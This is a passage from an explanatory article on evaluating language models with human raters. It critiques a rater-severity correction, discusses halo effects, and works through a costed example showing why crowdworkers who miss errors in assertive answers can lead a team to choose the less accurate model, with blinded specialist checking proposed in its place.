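The T5 model had the highest raw average among the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries of similar articles and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

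The new ranking may be wrong, however. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, and correcting for severity should not have changed the order so much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because a joint model didn't work, so a rater who scored one system's summaries low could count as severe for that system even if the summaries were bad. They call the results a proof of concept, and they had no expert reference to show which ranking was more accurate.

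The correction also doesn't address halo. It treats the four marks as signs of a single underlying quality, and the marks fitted that assumption fairly well, with an average internal consistency of 0.85. Halo would make the fit look even better, because it makes the marks more alike. The method needs no new ratings, but it works only if raters overlap enough to be compared. It is probably most useful for finding raters who need more training.

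### A small evaluation of factual accuracy

Suppose a team has €1,200 to find out which of two models makes fewer factual errors. That buys 3,000 judgements from crowdworkers, who cost €12 an hour and take two minutes to judge an answer, or 150 from specialists, who cost €48 an hour and take ten minutes to check an answer claim by claim.

Suppose also that model A writes assertively and has errors in 25% of its answers, while model B writes cautiously and has errors in 12%. If the crowdworkers miss errors as often as those in Hosking and colleagues' study, they will report errors in about 2% of A's answers and 7% of B's. With 1,500 answers from each model, the standard error of that five-percentage-point gap is less than one percentage point. The team would almost certainly choose the wrong model, and spending more on ratings would only increase its confidence in that choice.

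It is better to give both models the same 60 questions and have specialists check the 120 answers, which takes 20 hours. Someone first removes the models' names and rewrites the answers as short, plain claims to hide their tone. A specialist then checks the claims from both answers to a question together, in random order, to avoid looking things up twice. In the remaining five hours, a second specialist rechecks 30 answers without seeing the first one's verdicts. This shows how often specialists disagree, but not whether they make the same mistake.

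If the specialists' verdicts are right, they should find a gap of about 13 points with a standard error of 7, which leaves about a 3% chance of ranking the models in the wrong order. The same budget couldn't separate models with error rates of 20% and 25%, because reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 1,100 questions. If the specialists find a gap that small, the team should report that it can't tell which model is more accurate.
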